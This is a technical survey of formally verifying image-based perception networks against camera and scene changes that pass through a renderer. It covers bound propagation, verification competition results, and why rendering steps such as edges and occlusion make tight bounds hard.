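# Formal verification of image-based perception networks against scene changes passed through a renderer

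## What is to be proved, and the parts of the pipeline

Formal verification of a perception network is the attempt to prove that a neural network which takes an image and returns a class, a box or a position gives an acceptable answer on every image in a set, by reasoning over the whole set at once. The field developed around adversarial examples, which are images changed so slightly that people overlook the change but a classifier gives a different answer. Much of its work still concerns independent noise on the pixels. For a camera mounted on a car or an aircraft, other changes also matter. When the camera moves, an object turns or the light shifts, thousands of pixels change together in a pattern that depends on the scene. A proof about such changes has to cover both the network and the step that turns a scene into an image.

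Suppose a car's road-sign classifier has to recognise a stop sign twenty metres ahead. The camera behind the windscreen may sit up to ten centimetres to either side of its intended place and point up to one degree to the left or right. Two numbers, the shift and the angle, then describe every situation of interest. These are the *scene parameters*, written s. In other problems, s also includes the pose of an object or the direction of the light. A *renderer* g, which is a graphics program or, in the real car, the camera itself, turns s into an image g(s) of, say, 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in total. The *perception network* p takes those values and returns a score for each of a few dozen classes of sign.

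The statement to prove about this chain is:

for all s in S, Φ(s, p(g(s)))

S is the set of scenes that the proof should cover, here the rectangle of all shifts between −10 and +10 centimetres and all angles between −1 and +1 degree. Φ is a condition that is either true or false once the scene and the network's output are known. For the stop sign, Φ is "the score for *stop* exceeds every other score", which does not depend on s because the sign is the same throughout S. If a network instead estimates how far an aircraft is from the centre line of a taxiway, Φ might be "the estimate is within half a metre of the true offset", which depends on s because the true offset is one of its entries. A *certificate* is a proof of the whole statement.

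A certificate must hold for all scene changes in a specified range, whereas a test checks only the ones tried. Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, give the example of an attacker who tries a million rotation angles between 0 and 90 degrees. Even if the classifier is right at 30 degrees and at 30.00009 degrees, an angle between the two may fool it. A *semantic perturbation*, meaning a change in the scene parameters, usually takes real values, so no finite set of trials can cover them all. Shifting a picture by whole pixels is an exception because a computer can try every shift.

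### Why the renderer belongs in the statement

The formula with g inside it comes from *CAMUS*, a paper by Girard-Satabin, Charpiat and colleagues for the 2020 European Conference on Artificial Intelligence. They argue that without g, the statement has to range over images directly: for all x in some set, some condition on p(x). Nobody can specify either the set or the condition. Every array of 3,072 values is technically an image, but nearly all such arrays are noise, and there is no exact definition of the ones that show a pedestrian (their example) in any weather and from any camera angle. To state that the network found every pedestrian in x, the condition must say how many pedestrians x contains and where they are, and a procedure that could read this off any image without error would already have solved the network's task.

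Adding a simulator g to the formula makes it possible to specify both the set of inputs and the truth about each image. The set S consists of ranges of named parameters, and the parameter values s that produce an image also contain the truth about it. However, "pedestrian" now means whatever g draws when its settings specify a pedestrian. The certificate covers every image that g can produce and no others, and it does not establish whether those images resemble photographs.

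### Why a pixel ball is the wrong set

Much of the verification literature avoids the renderer by using a set of images that can be defined without one. A *pixel ball* is the set of all images that differ from a given image by at most a fixed amount ε. In the most common version, which uses the l∞ norm, the limit applies to each pixel value separately. This set is easy to define and reasonable for sensor noise. It is wrong for a moving camera because it includes images the camera could not produce and excludes images it could, as a small calculation shows.

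Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the white border of the sign has the value 0.9 against a background of 0.2. If the camera turns just far enough to move the border by one pixel, values along the edge change by 0.7, so a ball around the original image needs ε of at least 0.7 to contain the new one. But a ball of radius 0.5 around any image already contains the uniform mid-grey image, because no pixel value is more than 0.5 from 0.5. The network assigns that grey image only one class, so it cannot classify every image in the ball around a stop sign as a stop sign and every image in the ball around a speed-limit sign as a speed-limit sign. At least one of the two certificates is therefore impossible, however well the network handles camera motion.

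Small balls have the opposite problem, because they exclude images that even slight scene changes produce. Benchmarks typically use 8/255, or about 0.03, as a large radius. If each pixel averages the light that falls on it, an edge that moves by a fraction of a pixel changes the pixel's value by 0.7 times that fraction, so a ball of this radius covers a movement of less than a twentieth of a pixel.

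A pixel ball is a poor fit for the set of images a moving camera produces. As the camera turns, the image traces a curve through a space of 3,072 dimensions, and adding the sideways shift extends the curve into a surface. The curve covers a large distance because individual pixels change a great deal, but it is one-dimensional because a single number determines all of them. A ball large enough to contain the curve is equally wide in every other direction, and almost all the images in it are ones that no camera position yields. Mohapatra and colleagues describe the pixel ball as the special case of a semantic perturbation in which every pixel has its own parameter. For changes such as hue, lightness and rotation, they could certify ranges two to three orders of magnitude larger when they kept the dependence between pixels than when they first converted the same change into a pixel ball and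 then applied the same verification methods.

### What to ask of perception

The property Φ still needs content. A single network may go all the way from camera image to steering command, and Girard-Satabin and colleagues acknowledge that training everything together can work much better than designing the parts separately. They nevertheless propose a cut. A perception part p recovers the facts of the scene, and a reasoning part r turns those facts into a command. The strictest demand on p is that it undo the renderer, p(g(s)) = s for all s in S. Since no trained network will meet this exactly, the working version allows an error:

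for all s in S, ‖s − p(g(s))‖ ≤ ε

Here ε is a tolerance on the recovered scene parameters, in metres or degrees, not the radius of a pixel ball. The comparison can omit parameters that do not matter for the task, such as decoration or image noise.

Separating p from r makes the harder proof, the one about p, reusable. If the car moves to a country with different traffic rules, only r needs a new proof. Also, r works on a handful of meaningful numbers, and verifiers had already succeeded in that setting with ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft whose inputs are quantities such as the position of an intruder. The paper compares the restriction to the coding rules of safety-critical software, where engineers give up some freedom, such as the use of unbounded loops, to make guarantees possible.

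The renderer sets a lower limit on the tolerance ε. Suppose two different scenes s₁ and s₂ give the same image. The network then returns the same estimate for both, and that estimate can be within ε of both only if s₁ and s₂ are at most 2ε apart. For example, a small sign nearby and a large sign far away may look identical, in which case training cannot make the network satisfy a tight bound on distance. The authors remark that the relaxed property does not require g to give every scene its own image, which is correct as long as scenes that look alike are also close together in the relevant parameters.

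### Exact solvers, bounds and branching

The network is the easier of the two functions in the chain to reason about. It alternates weighted sums with simple nonlinear functions, most often the ReLU, which returns z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Each ReLU is either on or off, and once all these states are fixed, the network is a linear function. The difficulty is that n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states.

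Exact methods handle those combinations directly. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver takes a logical formula over real numbers and decides whether any assignment of the variables makes it true. The verifier gives it the network and the negation of the property, both encoded as a formula. A satisfying assignment is a counterexample, and if none exists, the property is proved. Mixed-integer programming can answer the same question, using a 0-or-1 variable to represent whether each ReLU is off or on. The general problem is NP-hard, so the worst-case solving time probably grows exponentially, but good solvers postpone choosing between on and off and often have to choose for only some of the neurons.

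Girard-Satabin and colleagues tried this approach on a toy problem. Their simulator is a short script that places one-pixel obstacles on a black image, and the network should answer "change direction" whenever at least one obstacle lies in the bottom half. The network's two hidden layers have half and a quarter as many neurons as the image has pixels. Their translator, ONNX2SMT, converts the trained network into a formula, and they added the input constraints and the property by hand. They then ran four general-purpose SMT solvers on the problem, with a limit of one hour for each image size.

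| Image size | z3 | CVC4 | Yices | COLIBRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 0.04 s | 0.08 s | timeout | unknown |
| 5×5 | 30.2 s | 61.2 s | timeout | timeout |
| 7×7 | 434 s | timeout | timeout | timeout |

The proofs establish that the network never misses an obstacle, even though at the two larger sizes most of the possible images had appeared in neither the training set nor the test set. It is harder to judge how much this adds to testing, because the paper's count of possible images doesn't match its stated input constraint. The paper counts 19,650 possible images at 7×7, which is exactly the number with at most three white pixels, and a computer can run such a small network on all of them in moments. The stated constraint, that each pixel is 0 or 1, allows 2⁴⁹ images, or about 560 trillion, which is far too many to test one by one. Either way, z3 took some ten thousand times as long with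 about five times as many pixels.

The toy example also avoids the hard part of the proposal. One can read the right answer directly from the pixels, so the example did not need to separate perception from reasoning, and the formula describes the simulator's possible outputs instead of the simulator itself. The paper acknowledges that there is still no way to encode a real simulator in enough detail for the solver to exploit its inner workings, and leaves this to future work.

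Verifiers that scale further first compute guaranteed bounds, which may not be exact. This is called *bound propagation*, and a network with one input and two neurons illustrates it. Let x lie between −1 and 1, let h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(−x), and let the output be y = h₁ + h₂. The property to prove is y ≤ 1.5, which is true because y is the absolute value of x and never exceeds 1.

Interval arithmetic computes a constant lower and upper bound at each step. Both h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 1, so it bounds y between 0 and 2, and the proof fails because these bounds don't capture that h₁ and h₂ cannot both be large. CROWN, the best-known method of linear bound propagation, keeps each bound as a linear function of the input. If z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then ReLU(z) is at most u(z − l)/(u − l) and at least αz for any slope α between 0 and 1. In the example, this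 gives h₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2 and h₂ ≤ (1 − x)/2. Adding these cancels x and gives y ≤ 1, which proves the property. The lower bound depends on the choice of slopes. Equal slopes for the two neurons give y ≥ 0, which is exact, while slopes of 1 and 0 give only y ≥ −1. A refinement called α-CROWN searches for good slopes automatically.

Both kinds of bound are *over-approximations*, meaning they contain every value the network can reach and possibly some it cannot. When the bounds are too loose, the verifier splits the problem into smaller ones, a method called *branch and bound*. In the example, one split at x = 0 is enough even for plain intervals, because h₁ is exactly 0 on the left half and h₂ is exactly 0 on the right, which gives y ≤ 1 on each half. A verifier can split the range of the inputs (*input splitting*) or fix a neuron as on in one branch and off in the other. Input splitting is infeasible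 with thousands of independent pixels but attractive with two or three scene parameters, which is a practical reason to include g in the chain.

A verifier is *sound* if it never certifies a false property, and *complete* if it also settles every case eventually, with no limit on how long that may take. A sound verifier may answer "unknown". *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a description of the tool PyRAT by its developers, who claim that its bounds always contain the true outputs and that it eventually reaches a yes or a no for ReLU networks. Completeness is possible for these networks because they have a finite number of ReLUs, and fixing each one as on or off leaves only linear pieces to check.

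### What the tools can reach

VNN-COMP has compared such tools every year since 2020, using common formats and cloud machines of equal cost. A tool earns 10 points for each instance it proves or refutes within the time limit and loses 150 for a wrong answer. The 2025 competition had 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), lists 13 tools and 24 regular benchmarks with 3,373 instances. α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor, won in both years. In 2026 it settled 3,164 of the regular instances, 1,982 of them with a proof. A deliberately simple entry that used CROWN and α-CROWN without branching proved 544. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second.

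The vision benchmarks give a better idea of scale than the totals. The figures below are for α,β-CROWN in 2026.

| Benchmark | Network | Set of images | Proved | Refuted | Instances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | residual networks, 2.5–3.8 million parameters | pixel balls, 32×32 images | 127 | 33 | 200 |
| TinyImageNet | residual network, 3.6 million | pixel balls | 139 | 38 | 200 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | from one altered pixel to all of them | 18 | 0 | 18 |
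| Vision transformers | under 80,000 | pixel balls, radius 1/255 | 123 | 0 | 200 |
| YOLO detector | version with a much smaller backbone | bounded noise, 52×52 images | 66 | 0 | 72 |
| Traffic signs | binarised networks, 0.9–1.8 million | pixel balls of five radii | 0 | 36 | 45 |
| MetaRoom | 0.5–7.4 million | per-pixel ranges for tiny camera moves | 93 | 6 | 100 |

Verification is thus feasible for networks of a few million parameters on thumbnail images, and the CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and transformer sets already excluded the instances that basic CROWN can prove. Size alone is a poor guide to difficulty. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table and all its instances were solved, while 77 instances remained open for transformers with a two-thousandth of its parameters. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances, but this result needs confirmation. No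 other entrant came near that number, ACT gave wrong answers or lacked valid counterexamples on ten instances elsewhere, and the benchmark contains hardly any false properties that would expose an error. No tool proved any instance for the road-sign networks, which are the closest to the stop-sign example. Their weights and activations take only two values, and in 36 of the 45 cases α,β-CROWN found an image inside the ball that breaks the property.

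Training for verifiability helps but lowers accuracy. Ladner and colleagues give figures for convolutional networks that Konstantin Kaulen trained this way on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. At a radius of 2/255, one network classifies 83.5% of the test images correctly and is certified on 66.0%. At 8/255, the same architecture classifies 57.2% correctly and is certified on 35.5%. In the calculation above, a radius of 8/255 covers less than a twentieth of a pixel of movement.

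MetaRoom is the only benchmark in the table that starts from a moving camera. It projects a dense scan of indoor scenes from a range of camera positions and records the lowest and highest value of each pixel. The verifier receives only these ranges, which form a box with a different width for each pixel and omit how pixel values vary together. The best tools settle 99 of the 100 instances, but the camera moves by only about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by 0.00025 degrees. A counterexample does not prove that the network fails in the room, because an image inside the box may not match any camera position.

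Two other benchmarks keep the link by joining a learned image generator to the network that reads its images, which reduces the verifier's inputs from thousands to four or five. Nine tools settled all 60 instances for a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft by camera, and the best tools settled 20 of 21 instances on a harder set with up to 68 million parameters. The reasoning part r in the scheme of Girard-Satabin and colleagues also benefits from a small input space. Some ACAS Xu proofs originally took days, but in 2026 three tools settled all 186 instances with a limit of 116 seconds each.

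A sound verification algorithm can still have an unsound implementation. The organisers of the competition's 2026 round include a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples, and across the regular track they recorded one wrong answer or missing counterexample for α,β-CROWN and 94 for NeuralSAT, which placed fourth. Rounding is a subtler problem, since many algorithms reason about real numbers while the deployed network computes with finite precision. When a tool reports that a property fails, it supplies an image that anyone can check, but users mostly have to trust the tool when it reports that a property holds. Ladner and colleagues name checkable proofs as a long-term goal for the competition.

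### Ways of handling the renderer

All these tools take a network and a set of inputs, and methods for scene changes differ in how they handle g. When a change can act on an existing photograph, such as a brightness shift or a rotation of the picture, a verifier can write g as a formula and attach it to the network as extra layers. When the scene consists of triangles and lines, a verifier can use exact geometry to compute which camera positions put which surface in which pixel. For photorealistic renderers, a verifier can carry bounds through every step of the rendering algorithm to obtain an *abstract image*, a set of pixel constraints that every image from the range of scenes satisfies. A *surrogate generator*, a neural network trained to produce images from scene parameters, can replace the renderer and leave one longer network to verify. If the verifier cannot inspect g, it can only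 sample it, and the result is a *statistical certificate*, which holds with a stated confidence. Engineers can also avoid modeling pixels by assuming a *perception contract*, a stated relation between the true state and the network's estimate, and proving that the whole system is safe whenever the contract holds.

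## Why the rendering step is hard to bound

A renderer is a program, and bound propagation can pass through any program whose operations all have guaranteed bounds. How much precision is lost depends on the operations. Linear bounds lose no precision on a linear operation and little on a smooth one if the range of scenes is narrow, but they can lose all of it where the result jumps. In *Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, Habeeb, Deka and colleagues give a formula for each step of a small renderer, which makes it easy to see where precision is lost. Its scenes are made of triangles with a colour at each corner. The camera can move but not turn, and there are no lights or textures.

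### From the scene to the image plane

The renderer first expresses every corner relative to the camera. A corner at (x₀, y₀, z₀) seen from a camera at (xₚ, yₚ, zₚ) gets the coordinates (x₀ − xₚ, y₀ − yₚ, zₚ − z₀). The last coordinate is the corner's depth, its distance along the viewing axis. All three are linear in the camera's position, so linear bounds are exact. If the camera also turns, the sines and cosines of its angles enter the formula. These functions are smooth, and over the ±1 degree of the stop-sign example the sine stays within a millionth of a straight line, but over a full turn no straight line approximates it well. When position and angle vary together, the renderer also multiplies two uncertain numbers, and linear bounds on their product are not exact either.

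The renderer next clips the scene to the camera's view, a pyramid with its tip at the camera. It discards triangles outside the pyramid and trims those that cross its faces. If trimming cuts off one corner of a triangle, it leaves a four-sided shape, which the renderer splits into two triangles. As long as the same edges cross the same face and the camera doesn't turn, the new corners move linearly with the camera. But the list of triangles now depends on where the camera is. When a corner leaves the view, the calculation takes a different branch, even if the picture doesn't jump. A verifier has to work through every branch that occurs in the range being verified, or find one bound that covers them all.

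Perspective division then makes distant things small. A corner with sideways offset x and depth z lands on the image plane at l·x/z, where l is the focal length. Because 1/z is smooth and convex, the straight line through its two end values is an upper bound and any tangent is a lower bound. Between depths a and b, the upper line exceeds the true value by at most a fraction (b − a)²/(4ab) of that value. This maximum error is 0.25% for a sign between 19 and 21 metres away and 33% for one between 1 and 3 metres away, and it grows without limit as a approaches zero. *Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) carries linear bounds of this type through a photorealistic renderer and allows division only by positive numbers.

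### Pixels, edges and hidden surfaces

Up to this point, the position of a corner changes smoothly as the camera moves. To find the pixel's column, the renderer divides that position by the width of a pixel and rounds down to a whole number. It finds the row the same way. The example camera of Habeeb and colleagues has 1,920 pixels across an image plane about 25 millimetres wide and a focal length of 35 millimetres, so a corner ten metres away jumps to the next column each time the camera moves 3.7 millimetres sideways. Over the 20 centimetres of the stop-sign example, it jumps more than fifty times, and other corners jump at other camera positions.

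Linear bounds cannot follow a jump closely. Suppose a pixel is 0 for camera positions up to s₀ and 1 beyond. The upper line must be at least 1 beyond s₀ and, because a line is continuous, at s₀ too. The lower line can be at most 0 there, so the gap at s₀ is at least the full height of the jump, however narrow the range. Ji, Li and colleagues, in *Abstract Rendering*, a later paper of the same name, list thirteen basic operations from which they build two photorealistic renderers. They prove that piecewise linear bounds can come as close as desired to any continuous operation. Sorting and the indicator, which returns 1 for a positive number and 0 otherwise, are the two discontinuous operations on the list. The verifier can still bound the indicator closely if it splits the range exactly at the jump, but it needs to know at which scene parameter values the jump occurs.

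Once it has located the triangle's corners in the image, the renderer applies another yes-or-no test to each pixel and colours it if its centre falls inside the triangle. The colour is a weighted average of the three corner colours. If the triangle stays fixed in the image, each pixel's weights are constants between 0 and 1, so the average is easy to bound. If the corners move, the weights, which are ratios of areas, also change, and the verifier again has to bound a division.

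Where several triangles cover one pixel, the renderer keeps the colour of the nearest. When two of them swap order in depth, the smallest depth changes continuously but the colour jumps. Habeeb, D'Souza and colleagues give an example in *Interval Image Abstraction for Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, with a red triangle at a depth of about 10, a green one at about 20 and a white background. One pixel is red from every camera position in the region analysed, and its bounds are exact. Another pixel, at the edge of the red triangle, is red from some positions and green or white from others. It takes at most three colours, but its bounds run from 0 to 255 in all three colour channels and so allow 16.8 million, including black and blue.

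Shading, which this renderer lacks, is easier to bound. In the simplest model, the brightness of a matt surface is proportional to the cosine of the angle between the incoming light and the surface's perpendicular, and is zero if the surface faces away from the light. This function has a kink at zero like a ReLU, which network verifiers already handle.

Computer graphics researchers who differentiate images with respect to the scene face the same problem at edges. *Pix2Vex* (2019) notes that a small change in depth can suddenly change a pixel's colour. *Differentiable Surface Rendering via Non-Differentiable Sampling* (2021) reports that converting triangles to pixels gives useful derivatives inside a shape but zero derivatives where one surface hides another, and that blurring the finished image does not recover the missing derivatives. As a remedy, *DiffCSG* (2024) blends the pixels along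 an outline according to how much of each pixel the surface covers. Blending turns the jump into a steep ramp, so bounds tighten as the range of scene changes shrinks. It is also closer to how a real sensor works, because a sensor's pixels collect light over an area.

Other remedies help a verifier less. The survey *Differentiable Rendering* (2020) describes soft renderers, which replace the choice of the nearest triangle with a weighted sum over all relevant ones. This changes the image, so a certificate for a soft renderer carries over to the original only with a bound on the difference. In *Rasterized Edge Gradients*, Pidhorskyi, Simon and colleagues (2024) change only how they compute derivatives, so every jump in the image remains.

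Derivatives can help find failures but do not rule them out. *Analyzing and Improving Neural Networks by Generating Semantic Counterexamples through Differentiable Rendering* (Jain, Chandrasekaran et al., 2019) used derivatives to search for scene changes that fool a classifier. The most effective of its three search methods lowered the classifier's accuracy from 98.6% to 48.5%.

### What production engines add

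Besides the positions of objects and the camera, Jain and colleagues list texture, lighting, time of day and weather among the features that determine an image. Game engines and driving simulators model these with steps that the small renderer omits. A texture is a stored picture wrapped around a surface, and for each pixel the engine calculates a position in that picture and looks up the colour there. Bounding the pixel's colour requires the lowest and highest values over every position the look-up may reach. Even a small patch of a brick wall or printed sign contains both dark and bright values, so the range is wide.

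A point is in shadow if something stands between it and the light, so computing shadows means repeating the nearest-surface test from the light's position. This produces a second set of edges, which move across stationary surfaces when the light moves. A reflected ray's path depends on where and at what angle it hit the first surface, so uncertainty about that surface carries over to the next. Turning a flat mirror by one degree turns the reflected ray by two degrees, and a curved mirror can magnify the change much more.

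Many photorealistic engines estimate the light in a scene by following random paths and averaging the results, so the image depends on random numbers as well as the scene parameters. A verifier can fix the random numbers, but the certificate then holds only for that sequence. It can treat them as extra inputs, but there may be dozens per path and many paths per pixel. Or it can bound the average that infinitely many paths would give, but it must then account separately for the noise in the actual image.

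All of this assumes that the verifier has access to the renderer's operations. Many commercial engines ship as compiled code, and some of the work happens in the graphics driver. Without access to the operations, the verifier cannot propagate bounds and can only sample.

### Two pixels and one camera

Even exact bounds on every pixel can be too weak for a proof. Suppose a camera at position s, between 0 and 1, sees a bright edge that crosses two neighbouring pixels. As s grows, light moves from the second pixel to the first, so that x₁ = s and x₂ = 1 − s. The network computes x₁ + x₂ − 0.5, and the property requires this output to stay positive. The property holds, because s + (1 − s) − 0.5 = 0.5 for every s. But the exact bounds on each pixel are 0 and 1, and these bounds also allow x₁ = x₂ = 0, which would give an output of −0.5, so they can't prove the property on their own.

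A verifier that stores a separate range for each pixel records that x₁ and x₂ both lie in [0, 1]. Both ranges are exact, but they allow any output in [−0.5, 1.5], so the proof fails. A better network verifier would not help, because the image in which both pixels are 0 satisfies the stored ranges and the network returns −0.5 on it. No camera position produces this counterexample, as can happen with MetaRoom. If the verifier instead stores each pixel as a linear function of s, then s and −s cancel in the sum, both output bounds equal 0.5, and the proof succeeds.

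The interval images of Habeeb and colleagues lose this link because each one represents every combination of values from the separate pixel ranges. Ji and colleagues list the same weakness as a limitation of their method, which bounds each pixel independently. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) uses a format called ImageStar, in which all pixels depend on shared variables. In the two-pixel example, s would be the only shared variable. Finding the range of a single pixel takes more work in this format, because the verifier has to solve two optimisation problems, one for the minimum and one for the maximum.

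The same kind of loss can occur inside the renderer, before a pixel is finished. Ji and colleagues consider two white, partly transparent blobs with opacities 0.8 and 0.5, at depths x and x + 1, where x lies between −1 and 1. The first blob is always in front, so the pixel's brightness is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. But if each depth is bounded separately, the intervals are [−1, 1] and [0, 2], which overlap. A verifier that sorts by depth then has to allow either opacity in either position, and its bounds on the brightness widen to [0.6, 1.2], even though pure white is 1. Comparing the depths pair by pair instead of sorting them avoids this.

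### Cutting the range into pieces

Input splitting can make up for loose bounds, but the loss adds up over pixels. If the verifier cuts the range of s into k equal pieces, separate pixel ranges give a lower bound of 0.5 − 1/k on the output in each piece, so three pieces are enough for the proof. Now suppose the image has 1,536 such pairs, or 3,072 values, as many as the stop-sign image, and the network adds them all and subtracts 1,535.5. The true output is again 0.5, but the lower bound is now 0.5 − 1,536/k, so the proof needs 3,073 pieces, while linear bounds that keep the dependence on s need only one.

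Tighter bounds take longer to compute for each piece but require fewer pieces. For smooth functions, the error of interval bounds shrinks in proportion to the width of a piece, and the error of linear bounds shrinks in proportion to the square of the width, as in the formula for 1/z. Reducing the error by a factor of 100 therefore takes 100 times as many pieces per parameter with interval bounds and 10 times as many with linear bounds. With six parameters, the total number of pieces grows by factors of 10¹² and 10⁶, respectively.

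Ji and colleagues give an idea of the time involved. They checked a classifier while the camera circled an object once, cut the circle into 62,832 pieces, and needed between 880 and 1,140 minutes for three of their objects, or about a second per piece. If this rate held for more parameters, with only 100 pieces for each, the totals would be:

| Scene parameters | Pieces | Time at one second per piece |
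|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | under 2 minutes |
| 2 | 10,000 | 2.8 hours |
| 3 | 1 million | 12 days |
| 6 | 10¹² | about 32,000 years |

A camera that can move and turn freely has six parameters, three coordinates and three angles, not counting any changes to objects or lights. The pieces are independent, so they can be processed in parallel, but a thousand machines would still need more than thirty years.

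Cutting the parameter range into smaller pieces does not remove the jumps either. With two parameters, the settings at which an edge passes the centre of a given pixel form a curve. If this curve runs from one side of the range to the other, it passes through at least 100 of the 10,000 pieces. With six parameters, the corresponding surface passes through at least 10¹⁰ pieces. In every piece it passes through, the bounds on the pixel's value still span the whole jump.

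Li and colleagues measured the effect of splitting on a synthetic street scene with trees, with the camera moving up to 10 metres along one axis. Going from 100 to 200 pieces reduced the average gap between a pixel's upper and lower bounds from 0.47 to 0.41 and increased the run time from 48 to 82 minutes. Random samples gave a gap of 0.18, which is a lower limit on the true figure. The largest pixel gap was 1.73 in both runs, the full distance from black to white on this scale. These figures understate the benefit for verification because Li and colleagues merged the pieces before measuring. After merging, a pixel that is dark in one piece and bright in another counts as uncertain, whereas a network verifier that processes the pieces one at a time uses the narrower bounds from each piece.

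A verifier can also choose its cuts more carefully. Habeeb and colleagues divide a region of camera positions into equal cubes and subdivide only those where the network's answer is still unresolved. *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems* (2018), which concerns a robot that senses obstacles with laser beams, places the cuts according to where the beams meet the obstacles, so that the regions fit the geometry of the scene. For a camera, the same idea gives regions of camera positions within which the image stays exactly the same.

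## Writing the scene change as a formula on one photograph

A verifier that starts from a photograph instead of a scene model sometimes needs no renderer. Stronger light brightens every pixel by a known rule, and rolling the camera about its viewing axis rotates the picture. In these cases, the function g edits a stored photograph x₀, and the scene parameters s are the settings of that edit, such as an angle or a brightness offset. A certificate for x₀ does not cover a second photograph, even one of the same sign, so researchers report the share of test photographs for which the proof succeeds.

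### Colour changes as extra layers

Brightness and contrast are the simplest case. A pixel with value x changes to (1 + c)x + b, where c sets the contrast and b the brightness, and a cut-off keeps the result between 0 and 1. Since x is known, the expression is linear in b and c. Two ReLUs perform the cut-off, because ReLU(v) − ReLU(v − 1) equals v between 0 and 1, 0 below that range and 1 above it. The operation is therefore a small neural network with inputs b and c and one output per pixel value. Mohapatra and colleagues put such layers in front of the classifier they wanted to verify. The combined network has two inputs instead of 3,072, and existing verifiers need no modification to process it.

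Hue works in the same way. On a colour wheel that runs from 0 to 6, the red component of a pure colour at position h is

1 − ReLU(h − 1) + ReLU(h − 2) + ReLU(h − 4) − ReLU(h − 5)

Red is at full strength up to 1, falls to zero at 2, stays there until 4 and returns to full strength at 5. Green and blue follow shifted versions of this curve. The pixel's saturation and lightness, which don't change, determine how strongly the curves affect it.

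The table gives the largest change that Mohapatra and colleagues could certify, averaged over 200 test images. The last column gives the average change at which a grid search found a wrong answer, so no sound verifier could certify a larger average change. GTSRB is a collection of German road-sign photographs.

| Change and network | Separate range per pixel | Added layers | Added layers with splitting | Failure found at |
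|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue (scale of 6), CIFAR-10, 6 layers | 0.028 | 0.347 | 0.974 | 1.456 |
| Hue (scale of 6), GTSRB, 4 layers | 0.091 | 0.771 | 2.310 | 2.388 |
| Lightness (scale of 1), GTSRB, 4 layers | 0.005 | 0.134 | 0.332 | 0.365 |
| Rotation (degrees), GTSRB, 4 layers | – | 0.041 | 31.53 | 33.43 |
| Rotation (degrees), CIFAR-10, convolutional | – | 0.008 | 10.65 | 30.81 |

For road signs, the certificates extend nearly to the point where the network fails. But they depend on the formula being correct, and the paper's ReLU expression for one of the two lightness curves is inverted. At a lightness of 0.5, it gives 0 where the definition gives 1. The error may exist only in print, but a verifier that used this expression would return sound proofs about the wrong colour change.

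### Rotation and fitted bounds

The rotation rows show much smaller certified ranges without splitting. To colour a pixel of the rotated picture, a program turns the pixel's position back by the same angle, which gives a point between the pixels of the photograph, and averages the nearest pixels, giving closer ones more weight. As the angle changes, this point moves along an arc across the photograph. A given source pixel therefore has a lot of influence in a narrow range of angles and none at most others, which makes linear bounds on its influence loose. Mohapatra and colleagues found that ordinary splitting would take about 40,000 pieces. They reduced the computation by finding the range of every neuron separately for each of 100 slices, merging these ranges, and building the linear bounds only once from the result.

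Better bounds could not have removed the need to split. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that if one pass of linear bounds certifies a set of images, it also certifies every blend of those images. Two copies of a digit at very different angles can blend into something that looks like another digit, and a pass that covers both angles must then fail even if the network classifies the digit correctly at every angle.

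Part of the looseness comes from bounding each step of the rotation separately, since every step adds error. *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunović, Baader and colleagues, 2019) proposed treating the whole chain from angle to pixel value as a single function. Its system, DeepG, finds linear lower and upper bounds on this function for each pixel. One example is a pixel in an image of a handwritten digit that is rotated by an angle φ between 0 and π/4 (45 degrees).

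DeepG first samples the pixel's value at five angles between 0.1 and 0.7 radians, where it falls from 0.98 to 0.44. A linear program then finds the line that stays below all five samples and is as close to them as possible on average. This line, 1.07 − 0.90φ, is not yet a valid lower bound, because at φ = 0 it gives 1.07 and no pixel can be brighter than 1. DeepG therefore looks for the largest amount by which the line exceeds the true value over the range. It finds 0.08 with a tolerance of 0.02, so it lowers the line by 0.10 to 0.97 − 0.90φ, which is valid at every angle.

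The search for the largest violation is the step that turns a fit into a proof, and samples alone cannot provide it. DeepG uses *Lipschitz optimisation*, which relies on a limit L on how fast a function can change. If f changes by at most L per unit, then on an interval of width w with midpoint m,

f ≤ f(m) + Lw/2

The algorithm splits any interval whose ceiling is more than ε above the highest value found so far, and stops when no such interval remains. DeepG obtains L by passing intervals through the derivative of the transformation. The shift makes the final bounds valid wherever the samples fall, so the choice of samples affects only how tight the bounds are.

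DeepG certified far more images than interval bounds did. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it certified 87.8% of the correctly classified test images for all rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction, compared with 7.1% for intervals. On CIFAR-10 with rotations of up to 10 degrees, the figures were 87.8% and 28.4%. An attack found failures on another 10.8% of the CIFAR-10 images, which left almost none undecided. Combined changes were harder to certify. When a rotation of 2 degrees and a small shear could occur together, DeepG certified 54.2% of the CIFAR-10 images, while intervals certified none.

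A single straight line is a loose bound on a pixel's value when a bright stripe crosses the pixel. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (Batten, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses several lines for each bound, taking the highest of the lower lines and the lowest of the upper ones. Suppose the parameter s runs from −1 to 1 and the pixel's value is 1 − |s|, so the pixel goes from black to white and back to black. Any single upper line averages at least 1 over this range, but the lower of the two lines 1 + s and 1 − s matches the curve exactly.

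Adding more lines doesn't improve the lower bound in this example. The highest of several lines is a convex function, and a convex function that is at most 0 at both ends is at most 0 everywhere between them. At s = 0 the bounds still run from 0 to 1, however many lines the verifier uses. More lines can therefore reduce the amount of splitting, but the verifier still has to split.

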